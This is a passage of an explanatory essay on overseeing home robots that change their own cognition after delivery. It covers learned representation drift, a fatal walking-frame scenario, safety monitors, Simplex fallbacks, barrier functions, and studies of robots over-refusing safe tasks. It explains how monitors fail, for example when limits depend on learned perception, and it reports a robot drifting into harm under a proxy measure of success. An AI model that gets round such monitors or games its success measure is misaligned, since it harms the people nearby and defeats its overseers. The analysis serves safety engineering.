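# Oversight and accountability for robots whose cognition designers cannot control

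## What designers lose when a robot changes its own cognition

A robot's cognition is the software between its sensors and its motors that recognises objects, stores what happened earlier, plans steps and selects movements. Programmers once wrote most of it by hand, but much of it now consists of neural networks, large arrays of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network produces the desired outputs. Training usually ends before delivery, and the result is a *frozen robot*, one whose learned software changes only when its maker releases an update. But a robot can also keep learning in service. After a year in somebody's house, it may recognise, remember and do things that nobody at the factory specified or has seen.

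Oversight of these robots means limiting what they do, checking how they have changed and stopping them when necessary. Accountability means that someone pays or takes the blame for the harm they cause. Both depend on what exactly the designers no longer control.

A robot's *policy* is the part of its software that turns what it senses into actions. An *internal representation* is the form in which the robot stores what it has learned about objects, people, places, tasks or its own body. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts the results of the robot's actions. A *self-directed change* is a lasting change that the robot makes, from its own experience after delivery, to its policy, internal representations, world model, memory, planning or model of its body. An *update* is one such change, whether proposed or already in effect.

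Suppose an elderly woman who uses a walking frame lives alone with a home-help robot. The robot tidies every evening, and its software counts an evening as a success when the floor is clear and nobody objects. For several weeks, the robot often pushes the frame aside to reach a slipper or a newspaper. The woman is sitting in her armchair at the time and a visiting carer brings the frame back, so nobody complains. The robot's representation of the frame gradually moves closer to its representations of laundry baskets and shoes, which it treats as clutter to be put against a wall or in a cupboard. One night the robot finds the frame beside the bed and puts it away in the hall. The woman gets up in the dark, reaches for it and falls. The motors and sensors all worked properly, the maker had written no rule about walking frames, and nobody in the house had told the robot to move this one.

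### The five parts and the rule that changes them

Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, divide a deployed humanoid (a robot built roughly like a person) into five parts that can change after delivery. Their scheme fits any home-help robot equally well. They write the state of the robot as

s(τ) = (π(τ), Φ(τ), M(τ), W(τ), B(τ))

| Part | What it holds | What might change in the walking-frame robot |
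|---|---|---|
| Policy, π | The rules for control and decision | A surer way of gripping the frame and wheeling it off |
| Perception, Φ | Encoders and estimators that represent the surroundings | The frame's place among baskets and shoes |
| Memory, M | Stored skills, replayed experience, the world model | Dozens of evenings on which moving the frame led to no complaint |
| Planning workflow, W | The way the robot splits a task into steps | A bedroom round at the end of the evening |
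| Body model, B | Calibration, shape, condition of sensors and motors | An allowance for a worn wrist joint |

A change in one part of a robot's cognition can lead to a change in another. For example, a robot that adds a skill to its library may then need a different control policy to perform it. In the walking-frame case, the change in perception is enough by itself to cause a problem, because the robot now applies an existing, previously harmless skill, putting clutter away, to the walking frame.

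The change itself follows a rule:

s(τ+1) = E(s(τ), e(τ), θ(τ))

Here τ counts rounds of change, not seconds. The robot before the change is s(τ), and e(τ) is the experience it has collected since delivery: images, forces, successful and failed attempts, and remarks from people. E, which Nguyen and colleagues call the evolution operator, is the learning procedure that takes these in and produces s(τ+1), the robot after the change. The settings of the learning procedure, such as how heavily to weigh one evening's experience, are θ(τ). These settings may also change, more slowly, under their own rule, θ(τ+1) = F(θ(τ), e(τ)). A robot with a working F changes how it learns as well as what it has learned. E also splits into five operators, one for each part of the robot. The operator for the body has no direct counterpart in research on self-improving software agents, which have no physical parts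 that wear out.

The robot runs two loops at different speeds. In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, it receives an input x(t) and produces an action a(t) = π(x(t)), while all five parts stay fixed. In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, E commits an update. A robot that feels a cup slip and tightens its grip is adapting only in the fast loop, so its five parts stay the same. The separation helps an overseer, who can test a fixed system between updates. This helps less if the robot adjusts its policy every few minutes, because that leaves little time for testing.

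What counts as a better robot is also something that the scheme makes explicit. Nguyen and colleagues define a lifelong objective V, the expected value of

Σ over τ of γ^τ × ( Σ over t of u(t) − ρ₁D − ρ₂R )

where u(t) is the usefulness of the robot's work at each control step and γ discounts later rounds of change. D is the cost of changing the body or the policy faster than anyone can verify the changes. R is the cost of losing skills that the robot had before. The weights ρ₁ and ρ₂ set how much these costs matter, and a side condition requires s(τ) to stay inside a safe region. Now apply this to the walking frame. A clear floor adds to u, a slow drift in one representation costs little in D, and the robot forgets no skill, so R is close to zero. Unless somebody has drawn the safe region so as to exclude it, the formula rates the fatal lesson as an improvement. Nothing has malfunctioned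 in the learning either.

Nguyen and colleagues use "self-evolution" for self-directed change in a robot, which excludes much that looks like learning. An update counts only if it meets three criteria. It must be *driven by experience*, meaning that it comes from the robot's own trajectories, data it generates itself or human feedback, and addresses a particular shortcoming. It must be *persistent*, a lasting change to the robot's state rather than a passing change in behaviour. And it must be *autonomous*, meaning that the robot has its own mechanism for starting to explore, reflect or reconfigure itself. Their survey also distinguishes active self-evolution, which the robot initiates, from passive self-evolution, which only outside data and control set off. It is hard to see how the passive kind meets the autonomy criterion. This matters in practice because the passive kind is close to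 what robot makers actually do.

### Prediction, inspection and correction

Saying that designers "cannot control" such a robot may mean that they cannot predict what it will do, that they cannot inspect what it has learned, or that they cannot change or stop it. Designers can lose any one of these abilities without losing the others.

A household robot might keep its knowledge as a list of plain statements and add to the list from experience. If it adds "walking frame: may be moved" in its fifth week, a technician can find the line in a minute and delete it, though nobody at the factory could have foreseen it. The designers have lost the ability to predict what the robot will learn, but its knowledge can still be inspected and corrected. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) explain why learning itself brings this loss. Some constraints that designers fix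 in advance determine the content of a robot's behaviour, while others determine only its form and leave open which sub-goals the robot will set itself and which competences it will acquire. The closer a design comes to open-ended learning, in which the robot's task is to keep acquiring competences throughout its life, the less its designers can anticipate, even if they know what kind of place it will work in. Van Lier and colleagues grant that fully open-ended learning is far from what applied robotics currently requires.

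Designers may also be unable to inspect how a system works but still able to predict its performance and replace it. For example, a frozen neural network might sort bolts behind a fence in a factory. Engineers cannot tell from its weights how it identifies a bolt. After it has sorted a million bolts, though, they know its error rate very well, and they can replace the network quickly.

Designers can lose the ability to correct a robot even when they can still inspect its program and predict its behavior, if their commands arrive too late. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) gives the example of a vehicle on Mars, twenty minutes away by radio signal, that its operator on Earth loses in a hole. If such a vehicle ran a short, fully documented program in fine weather, its engineers could read every line, see the hole coming, and know what the vehicle would do next, but they still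 could not stop it in time.

In the walking-frame case, the designers could no longer predict the robot's behaviour. They had probably lost the ability to inspect its cognition too, at least in the sense that nobody was in a position to notice a drift in one representation among thousands. The carer could still have corrected the robot by pressing its off switch, but she had no reason to. An overseer who can neither foresee nor interpret a robot's behaviour may not know when to correct it, which in a bedroom at night is much the same as being unable to.

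Koch (2026) draws finer distinctions in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, a philosophical analysis of self-modification in people and machines. Koch separates a system's access to itself from a designer's access to the system. A system has representational access if it contains a representation of its own rules, and causal control if it can change them. Inspectability and modifiability describe whether the designer can examine and change the system. An engineer may be able to read and rewrite a robot's weights even though the robot has no representation of them. Conversely, a person can often describe a goal that no neurologist can find in her brain. Loss of inspection and loss of correction are losses on the designer's side, and a designer may still be able to inspect and correct a robot that lacks self-knowledge and self-control.

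Koch rates the designer's access to current AI as "often high", because designers can read and rewrite its weights, code and loss functions (the formulas that score a network's errors during training). But reading the weights doesn't show them what the robot has learned. A technician can print out every weight in the perception module and still not know what the robot has learned about walking frames. High access does let designers copy, compare and restore versions of the system, which is very useful.

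Two further points from Koch help describe the case. The first is that changes differ in depth. A system may change a local rule, the mechanism by which it revises its rules, or the criterion by which it judges revisions. The walking-frame robot changed only a local rule. Had it changed the mechanism (a change in θ, in the notation above), the effects would have spread to everything it learned afterwards and might have damaged its ability to detect errors. The second point is that depth is independent of self-knowledge. A deep change can be blind, and the robot's shallow change was blind too, because no representation of the frame's status as new played any part in it. Asking the robot whether it had learned anything unusual would therefore not have revealed the change.

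Whether a system modifies itself also depends on where its boundary is drawn. If an outside trainer alters a network, the network has not modified itself, but the larger system made up of the network and its trainer has. Koch insists that anyone who speaks of self-modification must say where the boundary is and keep it the same from one example to the next. Much of the disagreement about today's home robots comes from shifting the boundary between examples.

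### From coder to creator of "software organisms"

The three losses happened at different times. Matthias, a computer scientist at the University of Kassel when he wrote, describes them as a gradual change in the programmer's job, and uses this change to argue that learning machines create a gap in responsibility.

The programmer begins as a coder, who writes the machine's behaviour statement by statement. She can inspect the memory at any moment, explain to others how the program works, and add or remove a line. Any error is hers, and she can find and fix it.

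The designer of a rule-based system gives up control over the order of events. She supplies facts and rules of inference, and a search procedure combines them in ways she may not know in advance. Some systems also add new facts and rules themselves. But the knowledge remains in explicit symbols, so she can check and correct it, and Matthias does not consider the loss a serious problem.

Neural networks do not store what they learn as explicit symbols, but spread it across a matrix of weights. The trainer can present test patterns and watch the outputs, but she cannot inspect the information inside the network. Matthias considers it even more important that she cannot see what information is missing. For example, she cannot tell by looking at the weights that a network has never encountered a walking frame.

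In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, so its training continues during use. Matthias's example is a group of sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower. If there is a week-long conference on the thirty-fourth floor, the lifts should learn to wait there, then unlearn it when the conference ends. Factory training cannot do this for them. But because the stored information keeps changing, even the indirect check by test patterns goes out of date. The maker must also permit errors, since the system learns by trial and error. A proof that the lifts will eventually approach the best possible service does not help the executive who waits half an hour for one today. Matthias grants that a maker may know that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, but this guarantees nothing about any particular lift. Similarly, the maker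 of the home-help robot might know how many objects in ten thousand its software misjudges without knowing that a walking frame is one of them.

In genetic programming, the computer generates a population of programs at random, discards those that do badly at a task, and recombines the more successful ones over many generations. The designer of a neural network at least chooses its architecture and decides what its inputs and outputs mean. According to Matthias, a designer who uses genetic programming loses even this minimal control, and a layer of machine-written code comes between her and the product.

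The last group is mobile agents, which are programs or robots that move about and act out of their designer's sight. The designer may not hear of a fault until long after it has caused harm. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, the robot dog that Sony released in 1999, which learns by experiment that galloping saves battery power and then runs into a small child. As with the walking frame, the robot draws a sensible lesson from a harmless measure of success, but a person is in the way when it acts on that lesson.

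By the end of Matthias's series of techniques, the programmer has become a creator of "software organisms", and the influence she has lost has passed to the machine's surroundings. The series describes very well where control goes, but it is slightly misleading as a ranking in which each technique is worse than the one before. With rule-based search, the designer loses only some of her ability to predict what the machine will do. With neural networks she loses the ability to inspect how it works, and when the machine learns in service she loses prediction and most of the assurance that testing had restored. Genetic programming produces code that a patient engineer can read, so she loses authorship and perhaps a great deal of time, but only some of her ability to inspect. When the machine is mobile, she loses the ability to correct it in time, but only while it is out of contact. Matthias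 wrote before household machines had a permanent connection to their makers. A home robot that sends its records to the factory every night is much easier to observe than his robot dog, though the arrangement may raise other concerns.

### Riegler's paradox of autonomy

Alexander Riegler's *The paradox of autonomy* argues that if a robot's surroundings increasingly shape it, telling it what to do will eventually stop making sense. Riegler begins with the accepted view that robots working close to people need a high degree of autonomy, partly for safety and partly because people are less predictable than objects. Engineers approach this need by focusing on output. A robotic lawn mower, for example, should cut the grass efficiently, and its autonomy is limited to choosing how to reach a goal its makers have fixed.

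Riegler maintains that living things control their *input* rather than their output. An animal drinks until it no longer perceives thirst. A thermostat is a simple version of this, switching the heating on and off to keep a temperature reading near a reference value. Higher animals have many such loops in layers, and each loop sets the reference value for the one below. A genuinely autonomous artefact would work the same way, with goals that emerged as it operated. An instruction would be just one more disturbance to it. Riegler borrows from the biologist Humberto Maturana the idea that a disturbance triggers a change in such a system without specifying which change. The paradox is that makers give robots autonomy to make them useful among people, but with enough autonomy, people could no longer instruct them.

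The home-help robot's maker looks at its output, a tidy floor, and finds nothing wrong. The learned software works rather like a thermostat, acting until it registers little clutter. As long as it does not register the frame as clutter, this amounts to tidying the room. Once it does, the command "tidy the bedroom" triggers an action that the speaker never specified and that depends on weeks of history she knows nothing about.

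A robot's maker can copy its software, read out its memory (subject to the earlier reservation about reading) and restore it to an earlier state, none of which is possible with an animal. This weakens Riegler's comparison with domestication, which he considers as a possible solution but finds discouraging because people have domesticated only 14 of 148 candidate mammals. Figure's *Helix*, a description of the software that runs the American company's humanoids, reports that one set of network weights operates two robots at the same time. Koch notes that the makers of a copyable system can test a modification in isolation before adopting it, whereas people considering a change in themselves have to rely mostly on imagining its consequences, with partial trials in the world.

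Whoever sets the reference value at the top of a hierarchy of control loops governs the loops below it. In existing robots that is the maker, who writes the reward or loss function and the learning rule. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of an artificial system that revises its own criterion of evaluation. Riegler's conclusion that instruction is impossible concerns such systems, and he offers no example of one. It may hold for them, but it does not follow that existing robots cannot be instructed.

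Designers do lose some control over a robot that changes its own cognition. The maker specifies the learning rule, but the robot's behaviour also depends on the household, which nobody specifies. This limits what a reset can achieve. Suppose that after the fall the maker restores the robot to its condition on the day of delivery. The reset erases what the robot had learned about the walking frame, but the measure of success is the same, and so are the slippers, the armchair and the obliging carer. Within a couple of months the robot may well have learned the same thing again. To prevent that, the maker must change the learning rule or forbid the resulting behaviour outright, and both require someone to have understood what went wrong.

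### What robots on the market learn after delivery

Published sources disagree about whether the robots a household can buy already change their own cognition. Nguyen and colleagues report that most humanoids remain static after deployment and that most existing robots discard much of the experience they gather. Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025) make the same point about AI in general in *Bridging the Gap*, writing that a network's parameters and learning rules stop changing once it is in use. But a product liability litigator, in an article on the legal site Mondaq, describes the design of a home robot as "an evolving neural network that rewrites itself through interaction with its environment" and says that Figure 03, the third humanoid from Figure, "learns in real time". The danger from such robots in the home is already present if the litigator is right, but some way off if the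 engineers are.

Figure's own documents support the engineers in the case of Figure 03. Its launch text describes a fast wireless link through which the whole fleet uploads terabytes of data to the company "for continuous learning and improvement", and Robotics & Automation News (2025) also refers to fleet learning in its coverage of the October launch. The launch text does not mention individual robots retraining themselves in customers' homes. In a passage about the cameras in the robot's palms, it uses the phrase "continuous, adaptive control in real time" to describe the fast loop, in which a robot adjusts its hand to what the camera shows while its weights stay the same. This could easily be mistaken for real-time learning. Figure also has a large source of training data that doesn't involve customers' robots. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app through which the company collects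 recordings of physical tasks from people.

A trial in September 2026 also suggests that self-rewriting robots are not yet working in people's homes. Figure sent robots running a new version of its software, Helix 2.5, into thirty homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the company used a fixed version of the system for each task and did not adapt it from house to house. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robots completed the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for a comparable model that had not trained on the company's recordings of human behaviour. These numbers come from Figure and have not been independently reviewed. The trial was also designed to show that robots can manage without adaptation,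 which does not prove that no later product will adapt. Still, it would be odd to showcase a fixed system if a self-rewriting one were already in use in homes.

1X's home robot, NEO, is a harder case because the company's own advertising favours the lawyer. 1X promises on its product page that, with continued use, NEO "learns and unlocks new capabilities". Elsewhere it speaks of learning from every interaction, and in a press release, 1X (2026) claims that NEO is starting to learn on its own.

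1X's technical description, *Redwood AI* (2025), presents NEO's control model as a network of 160 million parameters that runs on the robot's own processor about five times a second. The network runs on the robot but is trained on pooled episodes from NEO and an earlier robot, EVE, gathered in 1X's offices and in employees' homes. Successful attempts teach the network which actions to produce, and failed ones help to train side tasks such as estimating where the hands and the relevant objects are. "Learning from every interaction" thus describes what goes into the pool. The press release of 2026 is about a different model, which draws on internet video and robot data to attempt tasks that NEO has no training for. In it, 1X calls this a first major step towards a future in which robots teach themselves, so even the company's own publicity does not present NEO as self-taught yet.

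If NEO lacks a skill, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely, which gives the company data from the customer's home. *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, in the Czech magazine SMARTmania, explains that each session improves the base model on which NEO runs, though owners may decline to share their data. In eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, chief executive Bernt Børnich says, "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." A firm whose robots each improved by themselves in their own homes would need that data less.

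The lawyer's remaining example is Tesla's Optimus. Mondaq quotes Tesla as saying that its robots are currently mainly for learning and data collection, and infers that their decisions change after purchase. But the article also says that Tesla has not yet placed units outside its own factories, and collecting data does not mean that a robot rewrites itself. The article also names the Unitree R1, a cheaper robot, but gives no evidence of how it learns. On the claim that many such robots are in use in homes today, Market Business News treated 1X's delivery dates in October 2026 as company plans, not as evidence of widespread household deployment.

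For Figure 03 and NEO, the survey is right about policy and perception. According to their makers, both change when the maker issues a release. Such a change is driven by experience and lasts, but the robot does not initiate it, so it fails the criterion of autonomy or counts at most as the passive kind. In Koch's terms, the robot is modified, and only the company and its fleet together could count as modifying themselves. This leaves the designers much more control than the lawyer supposes, because they can test a release before it goes out and they know which version is running in which house. However, if testing misses a mistaken lesson about walking frames, the release spreads it to every house at once.

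The one exception is memory, the part of the robot that people worry about least. 1X advertises a memory that NEO uses to personalise its dealings with the household, but does not spell out what it holds or whether it affects housework as well as conversation. Memory is one of the five parts, and an entry in it can be a lasting change even if no weights change. A robot with a frozen policy and a memory it can write to could learn from a few weeks of tidying that the thing with the handles goes in the hall, and that would be enough to cause the accident in the bedroom.

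## Setting limits that hold whatever the robot learns

An *operating limit* is a bound on speed, force, place or task that holds whatever the robot has learned. A *safety monitor*, a separate and fixed component between the learned software and the motors, enforces the limit by checking each command and overriding any that would break it. If the limit is 1 metre per second, the monitor checks every commanded speed against it in the same way, whether the maker tested the robot's policy for a year or the robot rewrote it last night. An overseer can therefore limit a robot's actions without predicting what it will learn or inspecting what it has learned. Someone still has to decide in advance which harms to prevent and express them in quantities that the monitor can measure.

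### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | Example for the home-help robot | What the monitor measures | Would it have prevented the walking-frame accident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Never moves faster than 1 m/s | Rotation of wheels and joints | No |
| Force | Never pushes harder than 50 newtons | Motor current, force sensors | No, a frame on wheels rolls easily |
| Area | Stays out of the bedroom | Position on a map | Yes |
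| Permitted tasks | Puts away only the objects on a list | Identity of the object in its grip | Yes, if the monitor can recognise a frame |
| Hours | Does no tidying between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. | Time of day | Yes |
| Payload | Lifts no more than 5 kg | Load on the wrist | No, the frame weighs less |

A rule such as "no tidying after nine" stops a robot from tidying away a walking frame at night, even if the person who wrote the rule never thought of walking frames. It also prevents other harm from night-time tidying that nobody has imagined, though it means that slippers stay on the floor until morning. Coarse limits like this are probably the best protection when a robot learns something its maker did not foresee.

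The six limits also differ in how much information the monitor needs. A clock is enough to enforce a limit on hours, while limits on speed, force and payload need only joint sensors and some arithmetic. The monitor usually gets the robot's position from cameras or lasers together with a map. Enforcing a list of permitted objects requires a component that can recognise what the robot is holding, and in a modern robot that component is usually a neural network.

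### The monitor, the fallback and the switch

The usual design for a safety monitor is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. It has three parts: an advanced controller that does the work, a baseline controller that does very little but is safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified. In the home-help robot, the learned policy would be the advanced controller, and a short program that stops the robot would be the baseline. The policy could then change every night without affecting the certificate, because the certificate doesn't cover it. A research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), also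 builds on Simplex because realistic learned systems still cannot be completely verified.

The rule for switching depends on a distinction that *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) sets out. A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety constraint. It is *recoverable* if the baseline controller can take over at that moment and keep the robot safe from then on. Because a robot has momentum, its state can be admissible but not recoverable.

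Suppose the kitchen is out of bounds and the robot is rolling towards its doorway at 1 m/s. The halting program needs 0.3 seconds to brake evenly, during which the robot travels 0.15 m. At 0.10 m from the doorway, the robot has broken no rule but can no longer stop in time, so the decision module has to act earlier. If the module checks the robot ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.10 m between checks, so the module hands over to the halting program once the distance falls below 0.25 m. At each check, the module works out where the policy's proposed command would put the robot by the next check. If the halting program could still stop the robot before the doorway from there, the module passes the command to the motors. Otherwise, the halting program takes over.

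The fallback has to suit the machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps military jets from flying into the ground by falling back on a predefined roll and pull. A wheeled robot can usually stand still, but a two-legged one falls over if it cuts its motors, so its fallback must be much more complicated and is harder to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the controllers occasionally issued unsafe commands. With this design, even the fallback could be a learned program, provided that the component doing the checking is not.

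Most of the difficulty is in the switching logic, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022). Its solution for autonomous vehicles is to compute the region the vehicle could reach in the near future and switch to the fallback if that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another vehicle could reach. Computing the region takes time, and a cautious estimate triggers the fallback more often than necessary.

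Designs also differ on what happens after the baseline controller takes over. In the traditional version, as *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes it, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently. A home robot built like that would need a visit from the carer every time somebody stepped in front of it. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the decision module returns control once the system is safe and stable. Phan and colleagues also retrain the neural controller after it proposes something unsafe, so that it repeats the mistake less often. Retraining is attractive, but it is itself a self-directed change, and somebody should check it like any other.

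Aviation offers an early example of a controller that learned in service within fixed limits. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that adjusted the flight controls in the air to help the aircraft cope with damage its designers had not foreseen. A limiter bounded the network's commands, and the aircraft could revert to its conventional control laws. The engineers simulated damage by freezing one of the tail surfaces. NASA reported that learning generally improved the damaged aircraft's response in pitch, but also made it prone to roll oscillations in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other. The limits allowed the engineers to discover this problem at altitude with a pilot on board.

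### Control barrier functions

A switch from full speed to full braking is crude. A control barrier function slows the robot gradually instead. Let h be a number that the monitor computes from the robot's state, positive while the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The monitor accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under that command and α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h is large and the robot may use up its margin quickly. Close to the limit it must slow down, and at the limit the right-hand side is zero, so h may not fall any further. A robot that starts inside the limit and always satisfies the inequality stays inside. Engineers call this property *forward invariance*.

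Take the distance d between the robot and a person who is standing still, with a minimum distance d_min of 0.5 m and α equal to 2 per second. Then h = d − 0.5. If the robot approaches at speed v, h falls at the rate v, and the inequality becomes

v ≤ 2 × (d − 0.5)

At 1.5 m the robot may approach at up to 2 m/s. At 0.75 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it is zero. A robot that starts at 1.5 m and always moves as fast as the rule permits would be 0.64 m away after one second and 0.52 m away after two, and would never reach 0.5 m.

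The monitor need not reject a bad command outright, since it can substitute the nearest acceptable one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give a formula that a processor can evaluate almost instantly. Write **v** for the commanded velocity, **a** for the gradient of h (the direction in which h grows fastest) and b for −αh. If **a**·**v** ≥ b, the command passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter replaces it with

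**v** + (b − **a**·**v**) **a** / ‖**a**‖²

Suppose the person is 0.75 m straight ahead and the policy commands 1 m/s forwards and 0.4 m/s to the left. The filter halves the forward speed and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot can still go round her.

The example ignores the person's movement and the limits on how quickly a real robot can change speed. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, then at 0.75 m the robot has to back away at 1.1 m/s to satisfy the inequality, and a wall may block it. Following the cap down from 2 m/s requires a deceleration of α × v, or 4 m/s², but a robot that brakes evenly from 1 m/s in 0.3 seconds decelerates at only 3.3 m/s². Such a robot would have to stay below about 1.7 m/s or use a smaller α. A smaller problem is that the monitor checks at intervals, and h can drift between checks. Yang and colleagues prove that the resulting error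 vanishes as the interval shrinks, and treat a hundredth of a second or less as short enough.

### How much distance a stop requires

The half-metre in that example was assumed. A safe distance for a moving robot depends on how far the robot and the person travel before the robot stops. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards her at 1 m/s, and the robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate.

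- The person walks for the whole 0.4 seconds: 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m.
- The robot travels at full speed while it reacts: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m.
- The robot travels at half its speed, on average, while it brakes: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 m.

Together these give 0.89 m, without allowing for errors in measuring the two positions or for an arm stretched out in front of the body. If the robot is any closer when it begins to react, it may touch the person while it is still moving.

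The person's walking accounts for more than two thirds of the distance, so a slower robot helps mainly because it stops sooner. At 0.25 m/s, with the same brakes and reaction time, the robot stops within 0.175 seconds and the distance falls from 0.89 m to about 0.31 m. The difference matters in a bedroom, where 0.89 m may be most of the space between the bed and the wardrobe.

### Building the limit into the policy

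A safety filter can make a robot hesitant if the policy was trained without it, because the policy keeps issuing commands that the filter cuts short. Yang and colleagues tried to get the same safety without a filter at run time. During training in simulation, a barrier filter corrected the policy's unsafe commands, and the reward fell whenever the filter intervened. The policy should then learn to issue commands that need no correction.

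They first tested this on a simulated agent that had to cross a flat world to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. They trained four versions and ran them in 1,000 random environments. The percentages are the share of runs that succeeded.

| Training method | With a filter at run time | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
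| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Yang and colleagues then trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid and ran it without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command would have driven it into them, and it climbed stairs with 14 cm risers using joint sensing instead of vision. On 30 cm steps, it succeeded with the barrier-trained policy but caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier. The researchers give no success rates for these demonstrations.

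The 38.7 per cent figure should worry anyone who oversees a learning robot. The policy trained with only a filter did worse on its own than one that had never had a filter, presumably because it had learned to rely on the correction. A good record with the filter on is therefore no evidence that the robot can do without it. The combined method did well, but it produces a careful policy rather than an operating limit. The caution is in the learned weights, so a robot that keeps learning after delivery may unlearn it. Simpler hardware may justify the loss of 6.3 percentage points if the robot no longer learns, but a robot that continues to learn should keep the filter.

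### Limits that depend on what the robot has learned

Every calculation so far depends on the monitor having the true distance, speed and braking time. If these values come from software that the robot has changed, the limit changes too, even though nobody has rewritten the rule.

Perception is the obvious weak point. Suppose that after some months among blankets and cushions, the home-help robot becomes slightly worse at detecting a person who is lying down. When it misses someone, a monitor that takes d from the same perception module will detect no person within 1.5 m and permit full speed, as the inequality allows. Existing robots come close to this arrangement. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), Google DeepMind announced that its reasoning model for robots, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can detect people nearby and bring a robot to a safe stop if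 someone comes too close. That stop depends on a learned model. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids users to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury. The card, published the same day as the announcement, is the better guide to how far the stop can be relied on.

Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on an earlier generation of the models, describes a design with semantic reasoning at the top and physical safety subsystems, such as collision avoidance, at the bottom. The system triggers these subsystems "when needed". An overseer needs to know what triggers them, because a mistake higher up does little harm if collision avoidance runs all the time on its own sensors, but collision avoidance that waits for a signal from the learned model is only as reliable as that model.

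Current safeguards largely overlook the body model, and Nguyen and colleagues consider this an important gap. Suppose the robot's brakes wear, or it learns to carry heavier baskets, and it now needs 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.3. While the robot reacts and brakes, the person walks 1.12 m. The robot travels 0.10 m while reacting and 0.30 m while braking, so the safe distance is 1.52 m. A monitor that still uses 0.89 m starts the stop 0.63 m too late. Freezing the body model therefore does not make the monitor safe, because the body has changed. But if the robot updates the figure from its own experience, one bad estimate can loosen the limit. A reasonable compromise is for the monitor to measure the braking distance itself in a short test each morning, and to accept longer values automatically but shorter ones only from a technician.

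For perception, the equivalent remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, such as a laser scanner near the floor, with software that never learns. Such a scanner measures distance very well but cannot distinguish a walking frame from a laundry basket, so an independent monitor can identify little of what is in the scene.

### Limits that leave the robot useless

Designers can always reduce the risk by tightening the limits, but at some point the robot is no longer worth having. With a separation distance of 0.89 m, for instance, the home-help robot could not hand its owner a cup of tea without first slowing almost to a standstill.

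False alarms have a similar effect. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day. Likewise, if the monitor wrongly rejects one movement in a hundred, it halts the robot 100 times a day for no reason, and the owner will soon ask somebody to turn the monitor off.

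Tests on current models show that caution can make a robot less useful. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots caused or risked harm and how often they acted safely and successfully. One commercial robot service, the Dream API, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but succeeded in only 28.2 per cent of them. It failed to put down a plate after the user had mentioned a peanut allergy, although the task was safe. The study also found that several leading models were much more hesitant when they controlled a real arm near people than in simulation. Four never managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to pass someone a small knife. Such hesitancy matters more in care work, which consists largely of handling things close to a person's body.

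### Harm that breaks no physical limit

The home-help robot moved the frame slowly, used little force, touched nobody and stayed in the house. No barrier function on distance or speed would have stopped it, because the danger depended on what the frame was for and who would reach for it later.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use *semantic safety* to refer to common-sense constraints that are too numerous to list. For example, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. Their team at Google DeepMind built a benchmark called ASIMOV containing thousands of such situations, starting from hospital injury reports and photographs of homes and offices. They also generated "constitutions", lists of rules in plain language that the robot's model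 reads before it acts. Even with the best constitution, the model's judgements matched people's in only 84.3 per cent of cases, though this was a real improvement over having no rules.

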